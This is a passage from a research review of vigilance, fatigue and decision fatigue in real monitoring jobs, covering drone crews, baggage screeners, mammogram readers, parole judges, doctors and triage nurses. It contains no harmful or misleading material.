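Shift rotation may still matter despite this result. The change slowed the rotation for pilots but sped it up for sensor operators, so a benefit for one group could have canceled out harm to the other. No second squadron kept its old schedule for comparison, so nobody knows whether fatigue would have worsened without the change. The survey also didn't test performance, so crews might have reacted faster than before even if they felt no better.

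Tvaryanas and colleagues blamed a shortage of staff. The squadron had 6.8 crews for each control station, but the Air Force required 12. The researchers also used a computer model of sleep and time of day to compare four schedules, and none did better than the one already in use. But all four kept the pattern of six days on and three off, because the squadron had too few people for any other. The simulations showed that rearranging the same shifts would help little. The researchers didn't test how much adding staff would help, although more days off would probably allow more sleep.

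### Twelve-hour shifts and burnout

*U.S. Air Force Special Operations Command Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operator Fatigue Levels* (Scheiman, Chappelle and Sanford, 2018) studied a squadron that had lengthened its shifts from eight hours to twelve. The 72 participants, about half of the squadron's operators, flew the Reaper, another armed drone. They worked five days on and two off, often switching rapidly between day and night shifts. They rated their own performance at different points in a shift on a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 was their usual level.

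| Average rating | At the start | After 3 hours | After 6 hours | After 9 hours | After 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning shift | 0.66 | 1.86 | 0.97 | 0.00 | −1.06 |
| Evening shift | 1.29 | 1.63 | 0.20 | −0.66 | −1.49 |

The crews thought they were at their best three hours into a shift, long after vigilance would have declined in a laboratory test. By the ninth hour, evening-shift crews rated themselves below their usual level. Pilots said they were sleepy in 30 percent of surveys before a mission and 48 percent afterward. For sensor operators, the figures were 16 and 38 percent. In interviews, about 62 percent of those who answered said fatigue affected their work.

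These ratings are good evidence that crews found the shifts too long, but weaker evidence about the last four hours. The researchers didn't measure performance or study a similar squadron on eight-hour shifts. They had also told crews that their leaders wanted to know how the longer shifts affected them, which gave anyone who disliked the schedule a reason to emphasize its problems. Scheiman and colleagues recommended returning to eight hours, which may well be sensible for the crews' health and safety on the drive home, though nobody has shown that it would prevent missed targets.

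Scheiman and colleagues cite other Air Force surveys of burnout. Among active-duty drone personnel, 26 percent reported high emotional exhaustion, compared with 14 percent in the Air National Guard and Reserve. For high cynicism, the figures were 17 and 7 percent. About 20 percent of operators reported psychological distress. Long hours, rotating shifts and too few qualified crew members stood out as the main causes.

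Burnout is a serious problem and may drive experienced operators out of the job. But it is a poor measure of vigilance, because a cynical operator may still watch the screen carefully, and enthusiasm may not keep an operator awake at four in the morning.

Most of this evidence comes from American military crews who worked from fixed bases before 2018. It may not apply to commercial drone pilots, or to soldiers who fly small drones near a front line and face danger themselves. More recent work on military aviation hasn't filled this gap. *Efficacy of Fatigue Countermeasures on Cognitive Performance and Operational Safety* (Alzahrani, Alessa and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research on military pilots from 2014 to 2025 and found seven suitable studies, each with 12 to 75 participants. None identified its participants as drone crews.

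### Fatigue in accident records

Accidents matter more than reaction times, but it is hard to tell how many result from fatigue. Tvaryanas cites an Air Force study that found fatigue-related problems in 12.7 percent of the service's most serious mishaps between 1972 and 2000. Alzahrani and colleagues link up to 20 percent of incidents and human errors in military aviation to fatigue. Neither figure is specific to drones. Investigators also have to judge whether fatigue played a part, and a crew that had been awake for 18 hours may have crashed for another reason.

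Walters and colleagues built a computer model of Army drone crews in 2002. It predicted almost three times as many mishaps with tired crews as with rested ones, but according to Tvaryanas and colleagues, the prediction was never validated against real data. The prediction follows from the model's assumptions about fatigue, so it isn't independent evidence for them.

Tvaryanas reports that Predator mishaps involving operator error tended to happen relatively early in the duty period, which doesn't fit a simple pattern of accidents increasing as crews tire. Part of the reason may be that some duty periods end sooner than others, so there are fewer late hours in which a mishap could happen. Tvaryanas suspected that crews were making mistakes because they had only just taken over.

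### Handing over an aircraft in mid-mission

A large drone can stay in the air for a day or more, so one crew has to relieve another mid-mission. In a changeover, a new crew takes the seats at the same control station. In a handoff, control passes to another station, as when a Predator crew near the war zone launched the aircraft and passed it to a crew in Nevada.

Handovers let tired people rest but also remove the people who know most about the mission. The outgoing crew may have spent hours learning who lives in a house and which car belongs there. The new crew has to learn this quickly, along with the state of the aircraft, and may not know what to ask. Tvaryanas describes mishaps in which the receiving station had the wrong settings, and others in which a new operator didn't fully understand what the aircraft's systems were doing.

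The best measurements come from air traffic control. In an experiment published in 1959, Kidd and Kinkade found that controllers performed markedly worse during their first five minutes in charge. The drop was about half as large if they had first worked alongside the outgoing controller or had watched and listened to the traffic.

A 1999 study of real air traffic control errors found that they were most common in the first 15 minutes after a controller took over, and that nearly half occurred within the first 30. The second figure is weak evidence that risk is higher early on, because if many controllers work for only an hour or so at a time, about half of all errors would fall in the first 30 minutes even if the risk never changed. The peak in the first 15 minutes is harder to explain this way, and it fits the experiment.

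Frequent handovers could cancel some of the benefit of shorter watches. If each drone operator performed poorly for the first five minutes after taking over, as Kidd and Kinkade's controllers did, a 24-hour mission would include 15 minutes of poor performance with eight-hour watches and an hour with two-hour watches. The shorter watches would help only if they prevented more errors than the extra handovers caused. Operators in Barnes and Matz's study preferred longer rotations because they felt these gave them a better grasp of the situation on the ground.

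A drone crew may need much longer than five minutes to catch up, especially if the important information is a pattern of behavior that the previous crew noticed over several hours. Overlapping the two crews' shifts should help, as it did in the 1959 experiment, but it requires more people on duty at once. The Predator squadron at Nellis had little more than half the crews it needed and would have struggled to provide them.

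## Does accuracy fall in real monitoring jobs?

Most missed events on real drone missions go uncounted, but airports can count how often baggage screeners miss a target. They add pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of passengers' bags and record whether the screener spots them. This has given researchers hundreds of thousands of known targets from ordinary working days. The hit rate falls during a session, but usually by very little. It varies much more from screener to screener, and the rarity of real threats probably causes more misses than 20 minutes of watching does.

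### How airports test their screeners

Baggage screeners look at X-ray images and decide whether each bag can go through or needs a manual search. Threat image projection software inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into some of these images, typically 1 to 4 percent. A screener who reports the threat learns at once that it was a test, and one who clears the bag is told they missed it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that airports use the software partly to make threats less rare and partly to identify screeners who perform badly. At many airports, European rules require screeners with a low hit rate to retrain and pass a test before they screen bags again.

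Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, compared screeners' results on 1.2 million test images with their results in 1,194 covert tests at the same airport, in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items through. Screeners with higher hit rates on the test images also did better in the covert tests. Even a rough comparison of screeners required about 100 test images per person. At five images a minute, a 20-minute session contains only about three test images, so researchers have to pool thousands of sessions to see how performance changes over time.

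The biggest gap in the data is the lack of false alarm rates. Airports record how many bags a screener sends for a manual search, but usually not how many of those bags contained a prohibited item. Without a false alarm rate, researchers can't calculate d′ or c, so a falling hit rate could mean poorer sensitivity, a stricter criterion or more lapses. Newer systems that insert pictures of whole bags, including harmless ones, could fill this gap.

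The test images aren't always convincing either. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of them, and estimated that 34 percent had a visible flaw or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65 percent of the images of loose items in trays, but only 8 percent of the images of bags. Screeners in Buser's study detected 79.5 percent of the items in covert tests and did better on the test images. Unrealistic images could also hide part of a decline over time, because even a tired screener can spot an obvious fake.

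### What happens during a working session

Meuter and Lacherez (2016), as summarized by Buser and colleagues, found the largest decline in the field data. They analyzed test images from an airport where screeners worked for up to 30 minutes at a time. Overall, the hit rate did not change with time on task, but among screeners who judged more than 5.4 images a minute, it fell from 94 percent to 92 after 20 minutes and 87 after 30. The share of threats these screeners missed therefore more than doubled, from 6 percent to 13. Most of the decline came after the 20th minute, when European rules normally require a break or a change of task.

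Buser and colleagues tested longer sessions in a 2023 field trial. For four months, 22 screeners at an international airport could work for up to 60 minutes at a time, while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. They judged 436,512 images in a quiet room near the checkpoint. The two groups had almost the same average hit rate, 85.5 percent with long sessions and 85.7 percent with short ones.

The article is confusing about the fall in hits at high event rates within the long sessions. Its text gives a positive coefficient (+0.140) for the interaction between time on task and event rate, which would mean that performance held up better in busy sessions. Its table and graph show the opposite, so the plus sign is almost certainly a misprint. The coefficients in the table imply these hit rates:

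| Event rate | Earlier in the session | Later in the session |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 87% | 88% |
| Average | 87% | 85% |
| High | 87% | 81% |

"Earlier" and "later" mean one standard deviation before and after the average time on task, and the low and high event rates are one standard deviation below and above the average. The change at the average rate was not statistically significant. Only about 15 percent of the images came at a high rate, so preventing busy periods would have raised the overall hit rate very little.

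The trial is weaker evidence than its 436,512 images suggest, because the analysis of hits in long sessions rests on 6,332 test images and 22 people. These people could also stop whenever they felt tired, and their sessions lasted 35 minutes on average, not 60. They gave a reason for ending 436 of their 1,170 sessions early, and in 129 cases it was their own choice. Results from the 50th minute therefore come only from people still working then, and some of those who were struggling had presumably stopped. In a survey, 15 of the screeners said the work became difficult after about 39 minutes on average. The trial is good evidence for letting screeners decide when to stop, within limits, but it doesn't show what would happen if an airport made everyone continue for an hour.

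Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, analyzed a much larger dataset of 642,035 test images, which 1,482 screeners at a European airport had judged over two years in sessions of up to 25 minutes. The hit rate fell by a tiny amount as sessions went on, and fell slightly faster when the event rate was high. Their model implies a loss of about 0.3 percentage points per standard deviation of time on task, or perhaps one point over a whole session.

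The differences between people were much larger. In the same model, a screener one standard deviation above average detects about 92 percent of threats, while one a standard deviation below detects about 80 percent. Choosing and training screeners well should therefore help much more than shortening a 20-minute session. Because the analysis excluded sessions longer than 25 minutes, it can't rule out the steeper drop that Meuter and Lacherez found near 30 minutes.

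Latscha and colleagues also compared screening at the noisy checkpoint with screening in a separate, quiet room. The hit rate was about 1.1 points higher in the quiet room, but it fell at the same pace in both places, so noise and impatient passengers don't seem to cause the decline. As sessions went on, screeners spent less time on images where they missed a threat, but took about as long as before to find the threats they detected. This fits the dynamic-allocation account, in which people save effort by giving up the search sooner.

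### Longer sessions with simulated bags

Experiments with simulated bags can measure false alarms, which most airport data can't. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) gave 71 professional screeners an hour of simulated screening on two occasions. Some worked without a break, while others rested for ten minutes after every 20 minutes of screening. Threats appeared in 12.5 percent of the bags on one occasion and in 50 percent on the other.

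Performance did not fall over the hour in either group, and sensitivity even improved slightly after the first 20 minutes. Breaks made no difference to performance, although screeners who worked without them reported more distress. Screeners' criterion for reporting a threat did change. When fewer than half the bags contained threats, screeners became more reluctant to report them after the first 20 minutes and made fewer false alarms, but when half did, they became more willing. Buser attributes this to screeners having to learn from experience how common threats were, even though the experimenters had already told them.

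"No fall in performance" therefore mainly means that screeners could still tell dangerous bags from harmless ones equally well. A stricter criterion for calling a bag dangerous would normally lower the hit rate. The test of whether the hit rate changed differently in the two conditions narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051), so the rate may have fallen slightly when threats were rarer. Real threats are also far rarer than one bag in eight, and missing one in the experiment put nobody in danger.

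A longer test did show a decline. Ghylin, Drury and colleagues, in *Temporal Effects in a Security Inspection Task*, analyzed data from 66 airline screeners who judged simulated bags for up to four hours without scheduled breaks. Hits, false alarms and the time spent searching each image all fell, while A′, a measure of sensitivity, did not change significantly. The fall in hits became significant only in the third hour, but the data came in one-hour blocks, which would hide any decline within the first hour. The researchers disguised the actual rates for security reasons, so readers can't judge how serious the loss was.

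### Why rare targets are easy to miss

Most screeners will never see a real bomb, and rare targets are easier to miss, even at the start of a session. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this target prevalence effect in 2005 with an artificial baggage task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate in that task was four times as high when 1 percent of the bags contained a target as when half did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports that trained radiologists and US airport screeners are susceptible to the effect too.

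People can miss most targets when those targets are very rare. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analyzed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92 percent of the targets that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

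Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect in a hospital. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1 percent of cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12 percent. Their false alarm rate was 27 percent in that session and 20 percent in the clinic, though the difference could be due to chance.

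A stricter criterion probably explains only part of the extra misses. If the radiologists had been equally sensitive in both settings, a criterion strict enough to cut false alarms from 27 percent to 20 would have lowered hits from 88 percent to about 83, but hits fell to 70. Perhaps the radiologists also searched less thoroughly when they expected to find nothing. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes research in which people looked at fewer objects in each image when targets were rare. The hospital comparison is imperfect because the radiologists knew that the later session was a test, and 50 cancers are too few for precise percentages.

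### How strict should a screener be?

Missing most of the rare targets can be the best policy if the only aim is to make as few errors as possible. Suppose a share p of the bags contain a threat, and a miss is exactly as bad as a false alarm. Signal detection theory then gives the best cutoff as:

β = (1 − p) / p

Before reporting a threat, the screener should require evidence that is β times as likely to come from a bag with a threat as from a harmless one. When half the bags contain threats, β is 1, and the screener should report whenever the image looks more like a threat than not. When 1 percent do, β is 99. If misses and false alarms have different costs, the formula becomes:

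β = [(1 − p) / p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The matching criterion is c = ln(β) / d′, which gives a hit rate of Φ(d′/2 − c) and a false alarm rate of Φ(−d′/2 − c). The table applies these formulas to a screener with a d′ of 2.5 who judges 10,000 bags.

| Target prevalence | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | β | Hit rate | Threats missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
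| 50% | 1 | 1 | 89% | 530 of 5,000 | 530 |
| 1% | 1 | 99 | 28% | 72 of 100 | 10 |
| 1% | 10 | 9.9 | 63% | 37 of 100 | 150 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.99 | 90% | 10 of 100 | 1,050 |

The screener is equally good at telling threats from harmless objects in every row. At 1 percent prevalence, when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best policy misses 72 threats because catching about 60 more would add more than 1,000 false alarms. When a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, catching those threats justifies the extra searches. The exact figures assume that the evidence varies equally for harmless and dangerous bags. Buser found that this assumption fits X-ray screening poorly, but under a more realistic model the best criterion would still be stricter when threats are rare and looser when misses are worse.

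At an airport, an unnecessary search wastes a few minutes, while a missed bomb can kill everyone on board. But screeners see false alarms lengthen the queue all day and almost never see the consequences of a miss. Latscha and colleagues suggest this could help explain the higher hit rate in the quiet room, where screeners didn't face waiting passengers. Threat image projection should also push screeners toward a looser criterion, because targets become more common and screeners learn immediately when they have missed one.

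In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards improved the detection of rare targets, but prevalence still had a stronger effect than reward. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the prevalence effect. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased the detection of rare ones. They also increased false alarms, as would be expected if people had simply become more willing to report a target.

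The 2026 experiments with probe trials were closer to threat image projection. Experimenters inserted known targets throughout a search task and gave participants feedback on them. This reduced misses, but mainly for the kind of target inserted. If the same is true at airports, practice with pictures of pistols may do little to help screeners find an unfamiliar kind of bomb.

### Mammograms, radar and security cameras

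Mammography has some of the best field data outside airports, because later diagnoses reveal many of the cancers that readers missed. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, studied 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women in England. The experts set their own pace and took breaks when they wanted. From the start of a session to the 200th woman, the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7 to 3.2 percent, and the average time per woman fell from 74 to 55 seconds. The cancer detection rate did not change significantly, so the researchers concluded that overall accuracy had improved.

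Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, reached a less reassuring conclusion from 2.9 million readings in Norway. In their model, the hit rate fell from 88.6 percent at the tenth woman in a session to 85.9 percent at the 150th, while the false alarm rate fell from 5.2 percent to 4.1. These figures imply that sensitivity (d′) barely changed, from 2.83 to 2.82, while the criterion (c) rose from 0.21 to 0.33, which is almost exactly what a stricter criterion alone would produce. The true hit rates were probably lower, because a cancer counted as missed only if a second radiologist had caught it.

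The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In England, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues estimated that the odds of detecting a cancer fell by 0.2 percent for every five women's scans read. Over 200 women, that is a fall of about 8 percent, with a margin of error from a 21 percent fall to a slight rise. In Norway, the number of cancers detected per 1,000 readings fell by 10 percent between the tenth woman and the 200th. The English data are therefore consistent with either no decline or one as large as Norway's.

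There is much less field evidence on radar. Apart from the wartime reports, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only one study of radar operators at work, in which researchers mixed simulated data into live air traffic. Its 16 operators showed no vigilance decrement, but a study that small could easily miss a modest one. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* (Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues, 2020) tested professional air traffic controllers with realistic traffic for 45 minutes at a time, but it used a simulator and mainly studied their brain activity.

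The available evidence on security cameras also comes from simulation. Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats* describes an experiment in which people monitored several cameras for two hours. They missed about 45 percent of the threats when there were two, but 25 percent when there were 25. This suggests that people miss a larger share of threats when threats are rare, but it provides little evidence about whether accuracy fell during the two hours.

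### Do laboratory watches exaggerate the decline?

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues argue that findings from laboratory vigilance experiments may not apply to real work. Participants know that no patient will die if they miss a cancer, so they may not try as hard as they would in a clinic. The researchers recommend letting breast screening experts work without interruption for as long as they choose. The researchers found only four studies of the vigilance decrement in real jobs, although they seem to have overlooked the one by Meuter and Lacherez.

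The field results support some of this argument. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point over a screening session, far less than the ten points or more lost in many laboratory watches. Experience may be part of the reason, since practiced screeners already know how rare threats are. But experience can't be the whole explanation, because the English mammogram readers still became stricter during each session, even though they presumably remembered from one day to the next how rare cancer was. A 20-minute break partly reversed the change, and they recalled the most women at the start of the day.

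Field data are also biased, mostly in ways that make workers look good. Tired people stop or slow down if they can. Screeners who do badly on the test images have to retrain. Rules already keep most sessions short, so few records show what would happen if people continued. The inserted targets may also reduce the decline that researchers use them to measure, because they make threats more common and come with feedback. Feedback limited the decline in two of the experiments by Robison and colleagues. Accuracy could therefore fall more steeply in a monitoring job without inserted targets than it does in baggage screening.

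Workplaces do not always produce better results than laboratories. Ghylin and colleagues describe a study in which trained inspectors used fluorescent dye to look for flaws. The inspectors' hit rate fell with time on task, but the hit rate of experienced participants doing the same work in a laboratory did not change significantly. In another study, an expert searching for weeds from a helicopter detected about half as many in the afternoon as in the morning, though the summary is unclear on whether the figure was slightly under or slightly over half. This loss is much larger than any in the baggage data, but fatigue and changing light could both have contributed.

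The type of task may matter more than where people do it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that classic vigilance experiments use brief signals, while a medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. A brief lapse does less harm when the image stays available, as in the Florida drone simulation, where images waited in a queue. Several of the results fit this distinction better than they fit a divide between laboratory and workplace. Sensitivity did not fall during an hour-long experiment in simulated baggage screening, while wartime radar operators got worse on real patrols.

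An analyst who checks drone images one at a time does work much like a baggage screener's, so the small declines in accuracy at airports are fairly good evidence about that job. A sensor operator who watches live video of a house does work more like the radar observer's.

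## Does making many decisions wear down judgment?

Baggage screeners send fewer bags for a manual search as a session goes on, and mammogram readers recall fewer women. A stricter criterion would explain both changes, but so might decision fatigue, since "nothing there" is usually the answer that creates the least work. If decision fatigue is the cause, the number of earlier judgments should matter as well as the time spent watching. The evidence that it does is weak. Some well-known studies reported large effects, but better-controlled ones have found small effects or none. How busy people are when they decide has clearer effects.

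### From self-control to decisions

The idea of decision fatigue grew out of a theory of self-control that Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed in 1998. They suggested that people have a limited supply of self-control and that using it leaves less for later tasks, a state they called ego depletion. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, describe the usual experiment. Some participants begin with a task that requires self-control, such as naming the ink color of a word that spells a different color, while others do an easy version. Everyone then does another task that requires self-control. If the theory is right, the people who began with the hard version should do worse.

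Kathleen Vohs and colleagues extended the theory to choices. *Time-of-day changes in physician clinical decision making* (Trinh, Hoover and Sonnenberg, 2021) summarizes an experiment in which shoppers who had to make many choices at a grocery store later tolerated less pain than shoppers who had only thought about the products. Vohs took this as a sign that choosing uses up self-control. But pain tolerance doesn't measure how well people decide, so the experiment is only indirect evidence that one decision harms the next.

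Ego depletion once seemed well established. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) recall in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise* that their meta-analysis of published experiments found an effect size of 0.62. Another team then found signs that small studies had inflated the average, and its corrected estimate was close to zero. Several groups of laboratories therefore ran the same experiments, following plans they had registered in advance.

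| Year of publication | Laboratories | Participants | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 23 | 2,141 | 0.04 |
| 2020 | 12 | 1,775 | 0.10 |
| 2021 | 36 | 3,531 | 0.06 |

With an effect size of 0.62, a randomly chosen depleted person would do worse than a randomly chosen undepleted one about 67 percent of the time. With an effect size of 0.06, that would happen 52 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance.

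*A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect*, a 2016 project led by Hagger and colleagues, produced an estimate with a margin of error from −0.07 to 0.15. This ruled out an effect close to the original estimate, at least for the task it used. Dang (2016), in a commentary published under the same title, objected that this task was too weak. In Baumeister's original version, people got used to crossing out every letter "e" in a text and then had to override the habit. The replication left out the step that formed the habit. In a statement quoted in Discover's *The end of ego depletion theory*, Baumeister and Vohs complained that they had approved the task under time pressure and never regarded it as a definitive test. They promised to run their own test.

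*A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) reported a test of ego depletion across multiple laboratories. Each laboratory used one of two procedures, and the combined effect was not significant. The data were four times as likely if there was no effect as if the effect was around 0.30. Vohs had defended the theory for two decades, so the result is hard to blame on hostile researchers. The effect seemed larger among participants who reported more fatigue, but that finding was exploratory. Englert and Bertrams still did not accept the project as evidence against ego depletion.

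*A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2020) did find a significant effect. It used the color-naming task, and its estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.16 after the researchers excluded people who might have answered at random. A small effect may therefore exist, at least with some tasks.

These results don't rule out decision fatigue. The experiments depleted people with brief tasks, while a nurse or an image analyst makes decisions all day. Decision fatigue also doesn't require a mental resource that runs out. Choudhury and Saravanan describe a shift among researchers toward explanations based on motivation and attention, and the opportunity-cost account of effort would predict that tired people look for easier answers. But the laboratory evidence no longer gives much reason to expect a large effect, so the case for one depends on studies of real decisions.

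### The Israeli parole judges

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) is the most famous of these studies. It covers 1,112 rulings that eight experienced judges made over 50 days on two Israeli parole boards. Most of the prisoners wanted parole, and the others wanted changes such as a transfer to another prison. A judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, with two meal breaks that divided the day into three sessions. The share of cases that prisoners won fell from about 65 percent at the start of each session to nearly zero by the end, and returned to about 65 percent after a break.

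Danziger and colleagues argued that tired judges took the easier option, which was to leave things as they were. Favorable rulings took longer on average (7.4 minutes compared with 5.2), and their written verdicts were almost twice as long. When the researchers' model included both the number of earlier cases and the time elapsed, only the number of cases was significant. However, the two had a correlation of 0.72, so this is weak evidence that deciding, rather than the passage of time, tired the judges. The breaks also combined food with rest, so the data can't show that hunger was responsible, as the popular name "hungry judge" effect implies.

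Critics were suspicious of the effect because it was so large. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, calculated that a fall from 65 to 5 percent corresponds to an effect size of 1.96, more than twice the usual threshold for a large effect. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, quotes the psychologist Daniel Lakens, who joked that if hunger affected people this strongly, society would fall into "minor chaos every day at 11:45".

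The study also depends on the order of the cases being close to random. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and concluded in 2011 that the order was not close to random. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break. Within each session, prisoners without lawyers usually came last, and they were less likely to win. Lawyers with several clients could also choose the order of their cases and might have begun with the strongest. Any of these practices could make the success rate fall during a session even if the judges never tired.

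Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they accounted for whether a prisoner had a lawyer, but they didn't report whether it became smaller, as both Glöckner and Chatziathanasiou point out. Danziger and colleagues also denied that the boards grouped cases by prison, but they had data on this for only five of the 50 days.

Glöckner described a subtler problem that would exist even if the cases came in random order. Suppose a judge wants to stop after about an hour and can tell roughly how long the next case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file. With five minutes left, the judge will start a short case but leave a long one until after the break. Favorable rulings take longer, so fewer of them will come at the end of a session and more at the start of the next.

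Glöckner simulated a judge who worked this way and never tired, and the share of favorable rulings fell steeply, much as in the real data. In one version, 12 percent of favorable cases would fit into the last five minutes, compared with 46 percent of unfavorable ones. Since 36 percent of all cases were favorable, favorable cases would make up about 13 percent of those that fit.

This version may exaggerate the problem. Its percentages imply that case lengths had a standard deviation of about two minutes, whereas Danziger and colleagues reported about five. With that much variation, a short case is a weaker sign of an unfavorable ruling, and favorable cases would make up about 27 percent of those that fit. This version also requires the judge to know something about the next case, and Danziger and colleagues say the judges did not. When Glöckner simulated judges without this knowledge, the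 decline disappeared. It returned, at about 15 percent, when the simulation made successive rulings slightly similar and left out the last 5 percent of cases in each session, as the original graph had.

In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), a team that includes two of the original researchers, examined new data from the same parole system. The data covered rulings from 2005 to 2008 and showed a similar but weaker decline. The decline remained when they analyzed prisoners with and without lawyers separately, and 11 other case characteristics did not vary with position in the session. They also tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little sign that judges' planning was the main cause.

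The success rate therefore probably fell somewhat during a session, though less than the 2011 figures suggest. Whether the cause was repeated deciding, hunger, mood or some unrecorded feature of the cases is still unclear. According to Andersson and colleagues, studies of other courts have found evidence both for and against decision fatigue. Chatziathanasiou warns that legal writers often cite the hungry judges as a reason to bring artificial intelligence into courtrooms, and that the evidence is too weak to support this.

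### Doctors late in the day

Medicine has produced many more studies. In 2014 Jeffrey Linder and colleagues reported that doctors prescribed antibiotics more often to patients they saw later in the day. This looks like decision fatigue, because writing a prescription can be easier than explaining to a patient with a cold why antibiotics won't help. But patients who come later in the day may differ from those who come earlier.

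In *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions* (2024), Maier, Powell and colleagues tested the idea on 262,456 consultations with 2,909 Australian doctors. They tracked how many patients each doctor had already seen rather than the time of day. They expected that as doctors saw more patients, they would write more prescriptions that are easy to give and often overused, and fewer that take more effort and are often underused.

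| Drug | Expected change | Change in odds after 15 more patients |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | Increase | 8.7% higher |
| Opioids | Increase | No significant change |
| Benzodiazepines (sedatives) | Increase | 6.3% lower, but not confirmed in a repeat analysis |
| Statins (for cholesterol) | Decrease | 21.9% lower |
| Osteoporosis drugs | Decrease | 25.0% lower |

Three of the five results fit the prediction. The changes are modest for any one patient. A doctor who normally prescribes antibiotics to 15 percent of patients would prescribe them to about 16 percent after 15 more consultations, and one who prescribes statins to 5 percent would prescribe them to about 4 percent. The analysis accounted for differences between patients, but patients seen after more consultations are almost always seen later in the day. If people with sudden infections take the last appointments and people with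 long-term conditions book early ones, antibiotic prescribing would rise and statin prescribing would fall even without fatigue.

Trinh and colleagues compared the first and last hours of the day for 20 American doctors. Sixteen ordered more tests per patient in the first hour, as the researchers had predicted because they expected tired doctors to avoid decisions. But the difference was statistically significant for only four doctors, and one of those four ordered more tests in the last hour, about 22 per patient compared with 15 in the first.

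Decision fatigue could explain that doctor's behavior just as easily, since ordering tests can be a substitute for thinking. This is a weakness of the whole field. When either more or fewer tests could count as evidence of fatigue, researchers who search enough records will often find something that fits.

*Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) collected 82 publications, 72 of them quantitative. Of the tests for decision fatigue, 45 percent found a significant effect. Chance alone would produce about 5 percent, but decision fatigue is not the only possible explanation for the difference. A change in the mix of patients during the day will also give significant results in study after study. Researchers can choose which decisions to examine, and positive findings are easier to publish. The review also found that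 studies defined decision fatigue inconsistently and measured it poorly.

### The Swedish triage nurses

Andersson and colleagues designed their study to avoid these problems. They wrote a registered report, meaning a journal reviewed and accepted their plan before they had access to the data. Two of the team also had no obvious reason to want a negative result, because they had earlier reported that surgeons at an orthopedic clinic recommended operations for about 40 percent of patients at the start of a half-day session but 20 percent at the end.

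The nurses worked for 1177, a Swedish medical advice phone line. For each call, the nurse rates how urgently the patient needs to see someone in person, on a five-level scale from "wait" to "immediately". Nurses on a normal shift of six to eight hours take about 21 calls, with less than five minutes between them on average. The researchers first explored 203,100 judgments from earlier years to find fair comparisons. They then tested their predictions on 231,076 new calls to 174 nurses.

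The main comparison used the hours between 1 p.m. and 5 p.m., when the morning and afternoon shifts overlap. By then, the morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked for a little over half an hour and taken about four. Both groups took calls from the same queue in nearly random order, so neither should have had sicker patients. Most nurses worked both kinds of shift, so the groups were also unlikely to differ in skill or caution. The other comparison used busy runs of at least five calls on each side of a break of 8 to 40 minutes.

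The researchers reasoned that when gathering information becomes more tiring, people gather less of it and rely more on what they already believe. They therefore predicted that tired nurses would more often choose their personal default, the rating they usually gave for that type of complaint. By the same reasoning, they predicted that tired nurses would give higher ratings on average, because sending a doubtful case to a doctor is safer and easier than asking more questions.

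Each Bayes factor in the table is the likelihood of the data if fatigue had no effect, divided by their likelihood if it had the predicted effect. Odds ratios above 1 and effect sizes above 0 are consistent with decision fatigue.

| Comparison and outcome | Estimate | 95% interval | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late or early in shift: personal default | Odds ratio 1.07 | 0.94 to 1.20 | 67 |
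| Late or early in shift: urgency | Effect size 0.05 | −0.002 to 0.102 | 22 |
| Before or after break: personal default | Odds ratio 0.91 | 0.77 to 1.06 | 26 |
| Before or after break: urgency | Effect size −0.04 | −0.103 to 0.020 | 48 |

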